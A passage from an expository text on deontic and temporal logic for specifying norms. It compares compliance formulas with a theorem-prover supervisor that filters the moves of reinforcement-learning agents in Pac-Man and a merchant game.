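The ⊗ operator suits fines and the privacy law better than it suits murder. The chain ¬murder ⊗ gentle would imply that a murderer compensates for the crime by being gentle. Governatori accepts that some norms may have this form even though fulfilling the secondary duty does not legally compensate for the violation.

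We can do without ⊗ if we only want to know which obligations are in force. Lang (2020) proved in *A Reduction in Violation Logic* that, for a family of these systems, replacing the assumption a ⊗ b with O(a) ∧ (¬a → O(b)) leaves the derivable obligations unchanged. The parking norm then becomes weekend → (O(¬park) ∧ (park → O(fine))).

This is the same pattern that produced a contradiction in the gentle murder. It produces none here, largely because the underlying logic is weaker than standard deontic logic and lacks the closure rule, so a duty to murder gently does not imply a duty to murder. The drawback, which worried Prakken and Sergot, is that a ban on killing no longer implies a ban on strangling. One also cannot derive a ⊗ b back from Lang's translation, and the translation does not settle when one chain implies another.

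### Describing runs without an "ought"

Three computer scientists who work on systems of interacting agents think that Governatori's example proves much less than people take it to. According to Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, it shows only that "obligatory" does not mean "always true" and "permitted" does not mean "eventually true", which nobody should have expected anyway. A temporal formula need not contain an "ought" at all. It only has to be true of the right runs, and the privacy law sorts runs into three classes that are easy to describe:

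| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violating | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy))) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The company in the example collects medical information at step 0 without an order, so its run is violating, as the lawyers said. If it had not collected the medical information, its run would have been weakly compliant.

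These formulas have no symbol for permission. Section 3 makes the right to medical information depend on the right to personal information, which exists exactly when there is a court order, so Alechina and colleagues write ¬order → ¬medical. They repeated this reply in a survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), arguing that the main classes of norms in the literature, including norms with deadlines and sanctions, are all conditions on runs.

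They also point out a weakness in the example that is unrelated to "ought". The company has to destroy the data *eventually*, so no finite record of its conduct could prove a violation, because it might still destroy the data later. A real law would set a time limit. "Before accessing it" is also a condition on a stretch of the run, and "¬read until destroyed" would express it better than a single label. Temporal logic can easily handle both refinements.

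Governatori anticipated some of this reply. He concedes that he has refuted only one formalization, and that someone could list the lawful runs and work back to formulas that describe them. He considers this useless, because people would have to do all the legal reasoning first, and checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs would tell us nothing. The second objection does not apply to the formulas above, because Alechina and colleagues derived them from the law, not from a particular company's behaviour. An auditor could use them to check any company's software and might well find violations.

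The first complaint is fair, because a person had to infer, without help from temporal logic, that the permission in section 3 amounts to having a court order. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) raise similar doubts about using temporal logic to check whether business processes obey regulations, where it also matters who does the legal reasoning.

Governatori also thinks the paradox extends beyond temporal logic. A situation in which someone has compensated for a violation is still legal in a sense. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", then the violation counts as permitted. He says the paradox arises in standard deontic logic too, and conjectures that every logic with this account of permission has some version of it. Alechina and colleagues avoid it because they do not try to represent permissions.

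### Why an obligation cannot be a temporal operator

Neufeld and colleagues largely resolve the dispute by distinguishing two senses of "representing a norm". Governatori was looking for an *explicit* representation, which would be a temporal operator that behaves like the "ought" of deontic logic. Alechina and colleagues offer an *implicit* representation, which is a compliance specification such as □(night → lock) for the duty to lock the door at night.

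Neufeld and colleagues prove that no explicit representation can also be true of exactly the compliant runs. Suppose a temporal operator Ought(p, q) meant "p is obligatory when q holds", and its negation meant "p is not obligatory when q holds". Suppose also that these formulas were true of exactly the runs that comply with the norms they represent. The only other assumption is that the agent can comply with some obligation. Let it be O(lock|night), and consider a run in which the agent locks the door every night.

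1. The run complies with O(lock|night), so Ought(lock, night) is true of it.
2. The negation ¬O(lock|night) means that the agent need not lock the door at night. This is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, including this one.
4. Therefore ¬Ought(lock, night) is also true of the run.
5. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same run, so there is no such operator.

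The proof depends on the third step. A duty to lock the door and a permission to leave it unlocked negate each other, so they cannot both be in force, but an agent that locks the door complies with both. Compliance therefore differs from truth, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The negation of □(night → lock) is ◇(night ∧ ¬lock), which means that the door is unlocked on some night, not that the agent was permitted to leave it unlocked. A defender of explicit representation could object that truth should match compliance only for obligations, not for permissions. The original formula would then pass the test, but only as a compliance specification, because an operator that behaves like "ought" must express a permission when negated.

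### Writing exceptions into the conditions

Temporal formulas do not override one another, so the ban on personal information has to state the exception for court orders in its own condition, as O(¬personal|¬order). Priorities work the same way, with an extra condition on the weaker norm that switches it off whenever the stronger one applies.

One such condition is easy to write, but the more the norms refer to one another, the more edits an amendment requires. Suppose the legislature decides that a person's consent also permits the collection of their personal information. Only section 1 of the law changes, because section 3 refers to the permission and needs no edit. In the temporal version, "order" has to become "order ∨ consent" in the ban on medical information too, and in every other rule that depends on the same permission. If people can later withdraw their consent, each of those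 conditions has to change again to "order ∨ (consent ∧ ¬withdrawn)". The finished formula also doesn't show which section of the law a condition came from.

Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that automates this work by generating compliance specifications from rules with exceptions, and they tested it on the merchant example. The algorithm checks every combination of basic facts, so 20 facts require about a million checks, but it only has to run once, before training.

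### Full and weak compliance

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a problem that careful rewriting does not remove. Neufeld and colleagues define two standards that a compliance specification could express:

- A run is *fully compliant* with a norm base if it violates none of the obligations in it.
- A run is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, the norm base contains another obligation whose condition is q ∧ ¬p, and the run complies with that one.

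Under these definitions, every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, whereas Alechina and colleagues call a run weakly compliant only if it has at least one violation.

In the gentle murder, the norm base contains the ban O(¬murder|⊤) and the contrary-to-duty obligation O(gentle|murder). There are three kinds of run to consider:

| Run | Full compliance, both norms | Full compliance, ban only | Weak compliance, both norms | Weak compliance, gentleness rule only |
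|---|---|---|---|---|
| No murders | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only gentle murders | no | no | yes | yes |
| At least one brutal murder | no | no | no | no |

The two columns for full compliance are identical, so the gentleness rule adds nothing to the ban. An agent that never murders never triggers the rule and so cannot violate it. In symbols, □¬murder implies □(murder → gentle). The same proof works for any primary obligation O(p|q). If the agent never violates it, q ∧ ¬p is never true, and the contrary-to-duty obligation never applies.

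The two columns for weak compliance are also identical, so the ban adds nothing to the gentleness rule. Someone who commits only gentle murders violates the ban but complies with the obligation that applies to violators, so the run passes. A brutal murderer violates the gentleness rule, and no further obligation can make up for that, so the run fails whether or not the ban is in the norm base. Both columns therefore correspond to the formula □(murder → gentle).

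Both results assume that no other obligation conflicts with either of the two norms. The result for weak compliance needs two further conditions.

No other norm may depend on the primary obligation being in force. The privacy law, as worded, fails this condition. If we delete the ban on collecting personal information, everyone may collect it, and section 3 then lets everyone collect medical information too. Deleting the ban is harmless only if we first rewrite section 3 in terms of court orders.

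The contrary-to-duty obligation must also not have a contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. Suppose we add a rule that anyone who murders brutally must at least do it quickly, and Smith commits one brutal, quick murder. With the ban in place, he is not weakly compliant, because he violated both the ban and the gentleness rule meant to make up for violating it. Without the ban, he has violated only the gentleness rule and has complied with the quickness rule, so he is weakly compliant. Deleting the ban has therefore changed the verdict. The chain ¬murder ⊗ gentle ⊗ quick is more lenient toward him than the definition of weak compliance, because in the chain being quick makes up for not being gentle.

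Weak compliance is a sensible standard for the privacy law, which explicitly accepts destroying the data as a defence. It is absurd for murder, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, because it lets an agent kill any number of times as long as it kills gently. Full compliance forbids the killing but gives the agent no reason to be gentle if it kills anyway.

The three formulas for the privacy law avoid this choice because they distinguish full from weak compliance. Adding an instruction to prefer full compliance to weak compliance, and weak compliance to violation, gives a ranking of the kind that Hansson used for Chisholm's paradox. But none of the formulas contains this instruction, and the ranking is coarse. Once a company has illegally collected one medical record, its run counts as a violation whatever it does next, so illegally collecting more records does not lower the run's rank.

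Neufeld and colleagues suggest that a more expressive language, linear dynamic logic over finite runs, may suit norms better. They say it can express weak compliance naturally, and cite work by Giuseppe De Giacomo and others on monitoring business processes. Its formulas can contain regular expressions, which are patterns that a stretch of a run may fit, and can specify what must hold after every stretch that fits. One could therefore write "after every stretch that ends in an illegal collection, destruction follows", which is close to the wording of a legal remedy. The logic can also express some conditions that linear temporal logic cannot, such as p holding at every second step.

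A richer language such as linear dynamic logic would only add convenience for the privacy law, since linear temporal logic can already express weak compliance with it. It would not help with the gentle murder, because the two collapse results compare sets of runs and do not depend on the language that describes them. A formula for weak compliance with both murder norms would still be true of exactly the runs that comply with the gentleness rule alone.

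## Vegan Pac-Man: a theorem prover that filters an agent's actions

One can work out the agent's duties afresh in each state, using a logic with its own "ought", instead of classifying whole runs in advance. A group in Vienna, working with Governatori, took this approach in 2021 and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, which another team had already turned into a small exercise in machine ethics.

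### A ban on eating ghosts

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and eats food pellets, while a blue ghost and an orange ghost wander. Touching a ghost normally ends the game. The maze also contains two power pellets. After Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts are "scared" for 40 time steps, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze in its normal state.

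| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a food pellet | +10 |
| Pac-Man eats the last food pellet and wins | +500 |
| A ghost catches Pac-Man | −500 |
| Pac-Man eats a scared ghost | +200 |
| Each time step | −1 |

There are 97 food pellets, and Pac-Man can eat each ghost at most twice. Clearing the maze takes at least 100 steps, so no game can score more than 970 + 500 + 800 − 100 = 2,170 points. A player who never eats a ghost can score at most 1,370.

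Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, made eating ghosts the forbidden act because a good player would eat them. The agent had to learn the rule from recordings of 100 games by a player that avoided eating ghosts. A method called inverse reinforcement learning searched for a reward function that would explain the player's moves. Its weights were −971 for eating a ghost, −234 for losing, +55 for winning and +3 for a food pellet. A policy trained on these rewards averaged 1,268.5 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A second policy, trained on the ordinary score, averaged 1,675.9 points.

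A third component, the orchestrator, chose which of the two policies made each move. Its only input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost, and it learned to maximize a weighted sum of the ordinary and the learned rewards. The agent ate many ghosts when the weight on the learned rewards was 0.215 or less, and almost none when it was above 0.22. With moderate weights, the orchestrator used the score-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switched to the ghost-avoiding policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back.

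An observer can see which policy is in control at any moment, but not which rule, if any, led to a particular move. Changing the norm would require new recordings and new training. Noothigattu and colleagues made the recordings with a trained player rather than with people. They trained it with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost and added 3% random moves to imitate human error. They had therefore already written the norm down as a penalty, and the agent recovered it from examples.

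### Where the supervisor sits

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the norm in writing. Their agent first learns to play Pac-Man by Q-learning, without any norms. The normative supervisor then sits between the part of the program that perceives the game and the policy that chooses a move. At every step it goes through the same cycle:

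1. The perception module passes on the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves that the walls allow.
2. A translator turns this information into logical facts and adds the rules of the norm base.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives the duties that hold in this state.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves from the list.
5. The policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

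The supervisor doesn't need a model of how the game will unfold. The policy works without any representation of the norms, so one can edit the norm base without retraining the agent. The supervisor does depend on accurate perception, which is easy in Pac-Man because the game provides every position exactly.

### Rules that other rules can defeat

SPINdle works with defeasible deontic logic. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules for what counts as what, rules for obligations, and a superiority relation that ranks some rules above others. Each rule is one of the following kinds, where the arrow → has a different meaning from the one it had in the formulas of standard deontic logic.

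| Kind of rule | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | p → q | if p holds, q follows without exception |
| Defeasible | p ⇒ q | if p holds, q follows unless an opposing rule prevents it |
| Defeater | p ⇝ q | if p holds, the rule can block the opposite of q, but it does not establish q |

In the cottage regulations, the ban on fences is the defeasible rule ⇒ O(¬fence), which has nothing before the arrow because it applies everywhere. The permission for cottages by the sea to have fences is the defeater seaside ⇝ O(fence), which blocks the ban without obliging anyone to build a fence. A rule that cottages on a cliff must have a fence could be added as cliff ⇒ O(fence) and made superior to the ban.

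To prove an obligation O(p), the prover carries out a three-step test:

1. It looks for a strict or defeasible rule for O(p) whose conditions hold.
2. It collects every rule for the opposite, O(¬p), including defeaters.
3. It checks that each of these fails, either because its conditions do not hold or because a stronger applicable rule for O(p) defeats it.

For an inland cottage on flat ground, the prover derives the ban, O(¬fence), because the conditions of both opposing rules are false. For a seaside cottage on flat ground, the defeater applies and no rule outranks it, so O(¬fence) does not follow and a fence is permitted. On an inland cliff, the prover derives O(fence), because the only opposing rule is the weaker ban. If those two rules were unranked, each would block the other and the prover would derive neither duty.

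An illegal fence does not defeat the ban. The fact "fence" and the duty O(¬fence) can both hold in the theory, and a contrary-to-duty rule such as fence ⇒ O(white) can then also apply. The logic thus distinguishes violations from exceptions, as Prakken and Sergot demanded. Deriving all conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the theory.

### From "do not eat ghosts" to "do not go north"

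The norm base of "vegan" Pac-Man contains one prohibition, ⇒ O(¬eat). But Pac-Man has no "eat" action and can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. The designer must therefore use knowledge of the game to write constitutive norms that connect these actions to eating.

Going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and in range to the north, meaning at most one step from the cell Pac-Man would enter. The ghost might not move there, but Neufeld and colleagues chose to be cautious and count any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating one.

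They then wrote this constitutive norm as a rule about duties:

scared, northRange, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

If going north would count as eating a ghost, and eating ghosts is forbidden, then going north is forbidden. This kind of inference follows from the closure rule in standard deontic logic, but in defeasible deontic logic someone has to supply a rule for it.

Suppose Pac-Man is in a vertical corridor at cell (2,3), with a scared ghost two cells to the north at (2,5) and the other ghost far away. Pac-Man can go north, go south or stop.

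| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5), scared | facts reported by the game |
| 2 | northRange | strict rule: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → northRange |
| 3 | O(¬eat) | the ban, which no rule opposes |
| 4 | O(¬north) | lines 1 to 3 and the rule above |

Going north would bring Pac-Man to (2,4), one step from the ghost. Stopping would leave it two steps away, and going south would leave it three steps away. The corresponding rules for stopping and going south therefore do not apply, and the supervisor returns the list "south, stop". If the policy assigns a value of 310 to north, 120 to south and 90 to stopping, Pac-Man goes south.

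The translator regenerates location rules such as the one in line 2 at each step, because handling the rules for every pair of cells at once would slow the prover.

### When every move is forbidden

If the list comes back empty, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". It goes through the possible moves one at a time and adds to the theory, as a fact, that the move is obligatory. Facts override defeasible rules, so this defeats every rule that forbids the move. The supervisor ignores the prover's conclusions and reads its log, which records whether each rule was applied, defeated or irrelevant. The score of the move is

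score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The supervisor returns the move with the highest score. If several moves tie, the policy chooses among them. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) tried the method on a version of the gentle murder. They kept the ban on eating ghosts and added a contrary-to-duty obligation: if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then took a state from an earlier game in which one scared ghost was directly to the east and the other was around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop, and each of these counted as eating a ghost. The following scores count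 only the two norms, not the auxiliary rules.

| Move | Ban only | Ban and "stand still" rule |
|---|---|---|
| East | −1 | −2 |
| West | −1 | −2 |
| Stop | −1 | 0 |

Under the ban alone, the supervisor returned all three moves. With the second norm added, it returned only "stop", which violates the ban but complies with the "stand still" rule. The ban rules out eating ghosts when this can be avoided, and when it can't, the secondary duty decides between the remaining options. The compliance specifications could not provide this behaviour. The demonstration covers a single recorded state, not a batch of games.

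The score treats all norms as equally important, so an option involving one murder would score better than an option involving two parking offences. The score also doesn't account for how likely a violation is. In the recorded state, going east leads straight into a ghost, while going west leads to a cell that the other ghost may never enter, yet both moves get the same score under the ban. The policy then breaks the tie, but it has learned to collect 200 points per ghost, so it is poorly suited to choosing which ghost to spare.

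The wording of the norm base also affects the result, because stating a ban twice doubles its weight. In the dissertation, Neufeld used this deliberately to create an "unfair vegan" Pac-Man, adding a second, redundant rule against eating the blue ghost. Over 1,000 games, this Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones, compared with 23 blue and 20 orange under the ordinary ban. But making one norm count ten times as much as another would take ten copies of it, and a legislature that repeated a rule would unintentionally change the agent's priorities.

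Neufeld also could not prove that the method always finds the move with the fewest violations, since this depends on how the designer writes the constitutive norms. When either of two moves would fulfil an obligation, the agent needs to make only one of them, but a rule that passes the obligation down to concrete moves would make both obligatory. The dissertation therefore describes a second version of the supervisor, which takes each possible move in turn, assumes the agent makes it, and looks for duties that would then be unfulfilled. This version provably selects a move with the fewest such violations, but has to run the prover once for every move in every state.

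### Six tests of 100 games

The 2021 tests used two policies. The "safe" policy was trained with a method that did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the policy learned to avoid them all. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. In the "vegetarian" norm base, the blue ghost was the only one Pac-Man was forbidden to eat.

| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
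|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, with "danger" norm | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the better test of the supervisor, since the safe policy rarely ate ghosts anyway. The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts the hungry policy ate in 100 games from 170 to zero. The policy's average score fell by 292 points, less than the 340 points per game it had earned from ghosts, so the supervisor seems to have removed little beyond the forbidden points. The differences in games won are too small to interpret with only 100 games per test.

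Neufeld and colleagues consider the safe policy's results under the vegan norm comparable to those of the 2018 policy-switching study, with the same 0.03 ghosts eaten per game and a score slightly below 1,268.5. But the 2018 study reports 0.03 and 1,268.5 for its ghost-avoiding policy playing alone, not for the agent that switches between policies.

### What the violation reports revealed

Whenever no compliant move exists, the supervisor saves a report with the time and the state of the game. A designer can feed the state back into the supervisor to see which rules applied. In most of the vegan Pac-Man reports, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. The only other case, a dead end with a ghost at its entrance, occurred once in 2,000 games.

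The 2022 article offers a proof that no other state forces a violation. The proof relies on the claim that two ghosts cannot block three or more open directions, which assumes that each ghost blocks only one. But under the article's definition of range, a ghost diagonally next to Pac-Man can block two, so the proof is sound for narrow corridors but not for open areas.

Vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in its 100 games, and there was no report of it. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered the cell of a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no rule forbade the move. The pellet then took effect before the game resolved the collision, and Pac-Man ate the ghost.

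The designers responded by adding a new norm, ⇒ O(¬enterDanger). They marked the places in the maze where such accidents could happen as "danger" and added constitutive norms under which moving towards one when a ghost is nearby counts as entering danger. In the next 100 games Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. A fall from one ghost to none is weak evidence that the norm helped, and in later runs of 1,000 games vegetarian Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts even without it. The episode does show how easy repairs are, since the designers found the fault and fixed it by writing a few rules, without changing the trained policy.

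### Exceptions, priorities and stricter norms

For the 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for 250 games instead of 100 and ran each test for 1,000 games. The hungry policy without a supervisor now won 90.9% of its games, averaged 1,607.6 points and ate 0.87 ghosts of each colour per game. The table shows the same policy under different norm bases.

| Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
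|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, with "danger" norm | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Vegan, all-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Vegan, switching to vegetarian | 90.6% | 1,215.8 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, cautious | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, over-cautious | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

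Pac-Man ate no ghosts in the first vegan test, but in a later test it ate 43 in 1,000 games. This is still more than 97% fewer than the 1,740 it would eat without the supervisor.

Two of the norm bases contain strong permissions that only a violation activates. Under the all-or-nothing rule, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one it may eat as many as it likes. Under the switching rule, it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour. The designers gave the supervisor a fact, "violated", that persists for the rest of the game, and wrote the permission as the defeater violated ⇝ O(eat). Under the all-or-nothing rule, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, 55 in violation and 42 legally. Under the switching rule, it ate 68 ghosts and committed 57 violations.

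Neufeld and colleagues regard these violation counts as significantly higher than in the ordinary vegan test. They suspect that the points from permitted ghosts influenced the learning module, so that Pac-Man got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This mechanism is plausible, and it would be a serious flaw in an agent that keeps learning under supervision. But the rise from 43 to 55 or 57 in 1,000 games could also be due to chance.

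When two norms conflict directly, the superiority relation determines which one prevails. Neufeld tested this with a "hungry vegetarian" Pac-Man, which had a duty to eat the orange ghost whenever it was in range, even though the general ban on eating ghosts covered both blue and orange ones. Without a ranking, the two rules would have blocked each other, so Neufeld ranked the duty above the rule that extended the ban to orange ghosts. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, won 89.3% of the time and averaged 1,343.5 points. The dissertation reports only 0.034 orange ghosts eaten per game, which is hard to reconcile with that score, because the plain vegetarian agent scored almost the same and ate 0.79. The same 0.034 appears in the results for unfair vegan Pac-Man, so it may be a copying error.

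None of these norm bases is very demanding ethically. The designers remarked in 2021 that Pac-Man offers limited opportunities for meaningful norms. Ranking two rules about ghosts shows that the mechanism works, but not that the rules of a traffic code would be as easy to rank.

### The limits of a filter

The last two rows of the table reveal the main weakness of the design. Cautious Pac-Man had to stay off the cells with power pellets, so that no ghost would ever be scared and the ban on eating ghosts could never be violated. It could still win, because the power pellets do not count towards clearing the maze, but its wins fell from about 91% to 14%. (Over-cautious Pac-Man had to avoid whole regions that contained food pellets as well, so winning was impossible.)

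Part of the reason is that the forbidden cells act as new dead ends where ghosts can corner Pac-Man, since it will not step onto a power pellet even to escape a ghost. The other reason is that the policy and the supervisor are separate. The policy's first choice may be to go through the power pellet's cell. The supervisor removes that move, and the second choice may be to stop. At the next step nothing relevant has changed, so the same thing happens again, and Pac-Man can stand in front of the pellet until a ghost catches it. A planner that knew about the norm would have taken another route.

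The size of the maze also matters. In a miniature version of the game with a single ghost, Neufeld found that the vegan norm reduced wins from 68.5% to 46.6% and the average score from 442 points to 25. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but a small maze has few safe cells, so he often dies when the norm rules out a move at the wrong moment.

The supervisor also checks only the next move. It can stop Pac-Man from eating a ghost, but not from entering a corridor where two ghosts will soon leave it no choice but to eat one. A shield can prevent this because it checks more moves ahead. Governatori and Rotolo had already shown that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising. The "danger" norm does this for a few known spots in one maze, but someone has to find those spots and write the rules.

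Even where the filter leaves good moves, the policy may rank them wrongly, because its Q-values include points from later actions that the supervisor will block. Suppose one permitted move leads towards a power pellet and has a Q-value of 300, of which 200 points are expected from eating a ghost afterwards. Another leads to ordinary food and has a Q-value of 250. The ban on eating ghosts makes the first move worth only about 100, but its Q-value is still 300, so the agent takes it. The supervised agent therefore plays the permitted move ranked highest by a policy for the game without the ban, which may not be the best move when the ban applies.

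Running a theorem prover before every move takes time as well. The theory for vegan Pac-Man rarely exceeded 50 rules, and SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop and 97 milliseconds at most. The lesser-evil calculation, which the supervisor rarely needed, took 46 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for a game, but Neufeld and colleagues expect trouble in applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly. They accept the delay in exchange for transparency. To address the problems with planning, they proposed using the supervisor's verdicts in training, for example by withholding any reward that results from a violation.

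## The pacifist merchant: the same norms as a temporal formula and as a rule base

A compliance specification avoids two of the supervisor's drawbacks, because the reasoning about norms happens before training and a shield built from the formula can look several moves ahead. Neufeld and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022 by applying the same norms to the merchant in the forest, both as a temporal formula and as a rule base.

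### The game

The forest is a grid of cells, some of which contain a tree or a rock. The merchant can move in four directions, fight, extract, pick up and unload. Extracting turns a tree into wood or a rock into ore, which the merchant must then pick up. It earns points for each extraction and each pickup, and for delivering its goods to the market on the far side.

Bandits attack in the dangerous cells. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over everything it is carrying. It can also try to escape, but if it fails it takes damage and the attack continues. In the version of the game used for the comparison, escape always fails and nothing depends on chance. The merchant may not step straight back into the cell it has just left, so it has to keep moving through the forest.

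Without norms, the merchant's best route collects as many resources as possible and passes through two dangerous areas, where the merchant fights. Q-learning needed about 8,000 practice games to find this route. Neufeld attributes this number to the many rewards and punishments that come in quick succession. A trained merchant plays every game identically, so each result below is from a single route and is not an average.

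### From a rule base to a formula

The conversion starts from a rule base in defeasible deontic logic and a list of the labels a state can have. The first algorithm runs SPINdle on every combination of labels to find which obligations hold. If SPINdle can prove an obligation O(p) but not p, the algorithm adds the combination to a list of bad states.

Neufeld gives an example with two norms. If a room is empty, one ought to save electricity, and having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two labels, "on" (for the lights) and "empty", have four possible combinations.

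| Lights | Room | Duty in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | occupied | none | acceptable |
| off | empty | save electricity | acceptable |
| on | occupied | none | acceptable |
| on | empty | save electricity | bad |

The compliance specification, □¬(on ∧ empty), forbids the one bad state. If there are several bad states, the formula forbids each of them. It does not need to encode definitions, exceptions or priorities, because the prover has already applied them.

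However, the published recipe for the formula can fail because it includes only the labels that are true in a bad state. In the cottage regulations, a fence inland is a bad state and a fence by the sea is not. The only true label in the inland state is "fence", so the recipe produces □¬fence, which also bans fences by the sea. Adding the negations of the false labels gives the correct formula, □¬(fence ∧ ¬seaside). For the merchant's norms, both methods happen to give a correct formula.

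Checking every combination of labels takes a lot of computation even in this small game. The merchant's states have 29 labels, mostly because each of five kinds of object has a separate label for the merchant's own cell and for each neighbouring cell. That makes 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations. The algorithm can leave out labels that have no bearing on the norms. The formula for the pacifist norms below contains only three labels, which leaves eight combinations, though the reduction would be smaller for a long legal code.

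The calculation produces a fixed formula, so running it once before training is enough. If the norms change, someone has to repeat the whole calculation and reconfigure the tool that enforces the formula.

### Describing actions by their results

State labels cannot express norms about actions. Suppose drivers must stop at a red light. No label records the act of stopping, so the first algorithm classifies every state with a red light as bad, even if the driver is about to stop. A ban on drinking while driving has the opposite problem, since no state counts as bad until the driver drinks.

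A second algorithm corrects for this. It tries every action in every combination of labels, running the prover again on the assumption that the agent performs the action. There are two cases in which it changes something:

- If the action fulfils every duty in a state on the bad list, the algorithm takes the state off the list and makes the action mandatory there.
- If the action violates a duty in a state that is not on the list, the algorithm prohibits the action there.

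The formula still cannot name the action, because the usual tools for learning under temporal formulas read only state labels. The designer therefore describes each action by what is true before and after it. Stopping, for example, becomes "driving now and not driving in the next state", which gives this formula for the red light:

□(red → (driving ∧ next ¬driving))

The formula is stricter than the norm. A driver already standing at the light violates the formula, because she is not driving and so cannot stop.

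Neufeld illustrates the difficulty with a car horn. If an oncoming driver swerves into your lane, you must sound your horn. The description "the other car is swerving now and is not swerving in the next state" does not reliably identify this action. It is false if the other driver ignores the horn, even though you have done your duty. It can also be true when you did nothing, because the driver may correct course unprompted. A reliable description must cover every possible outcome of the action and fit no other action. Whether one exists depends on the environment and on what the agent can perceive.

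### The environmentally friendly merchant

The first set of norms tests definitions and exceptions. The merchant ought to be environmentally friendly, and deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant has a strong permission to pick up wood if it is not carrying any. A merchant that obeys these norms and otherwise maximizes its reward should arrive at the market with exactly one piece of wood.

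To translate "pick up", Neufeld and colleagues used a label that is true only between a pickup and the merchant's next move. Here it is called "collected". The algorithms then produce a formula that simplifies to:

□((atWood ∧ hasWood) → ¬next collected)

The formula requires that a merchant already carrying wood not pick up more when it is in a cell with wood. The best route that satisfies the formula is the one the merchant takes under the supervisor. On this route, the merchant keeps felling trees whose wood it may not take, because each extraction earns a small reward.

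A stricter variant closes this gap. Felling a tree now counts as deforestation too, and the merchant may fell one only if it may pick up wood. One permission thus depends on another, as in Governatori's privacy law. The algorithms add a second condition to the formula:

□((atTree ∧ hasWood) → ¬next atWood)

The merchant again takes the same route under the formula as under the supervisor, felling only one tree and taking its wood. So a temporal formula can express chains of permissions, provided that a theorem prover has worked out their consequences first.

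However, the new condition is too broad. It describes felling a tree as being "at a tree now and at wood in the next state". Suppose some wood is already lying on the ground in the cell next to a tree. A merchant that is carrying wood and walks from the tree to that cell fits this description, so the formula forbids the step even if the merchant touches neither the tree nor the wood on the ground. The map used in the comparison has no such cell, so the routes still agree.

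As with the privacy law, the formulas don't show where their conditions come from. Neither mentions deforestation or the duty to be environmentally friendly, and Neufeld counts this as a loss of transparency.

### The pacifist merchant

The second set of norms is the ban on dangerous areas and the contrary-to-duty obligation to negotiate, which the merchant fulfils by unloading its goods. The map tests both norms, because the merchant cannot avoid danger at first but can later choose between a safe path and a more rewarding one through danger.

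Given both norms, the algorithms list as bad every state in which the merchant is in danger, whatever it is carrying. The resulting formula is equivalent to □¬danger, and a merchant that obeys it can never leave the area around its home. The formula no longer includes the duty to negotiate, as expected from the result about full compliance.

Neufeld and colleagues then tried weak compliance, deleting the ban on danger and running the algorithms again on what remained. This time they obtained:

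□(danger → (¬empty ∧ next empty))

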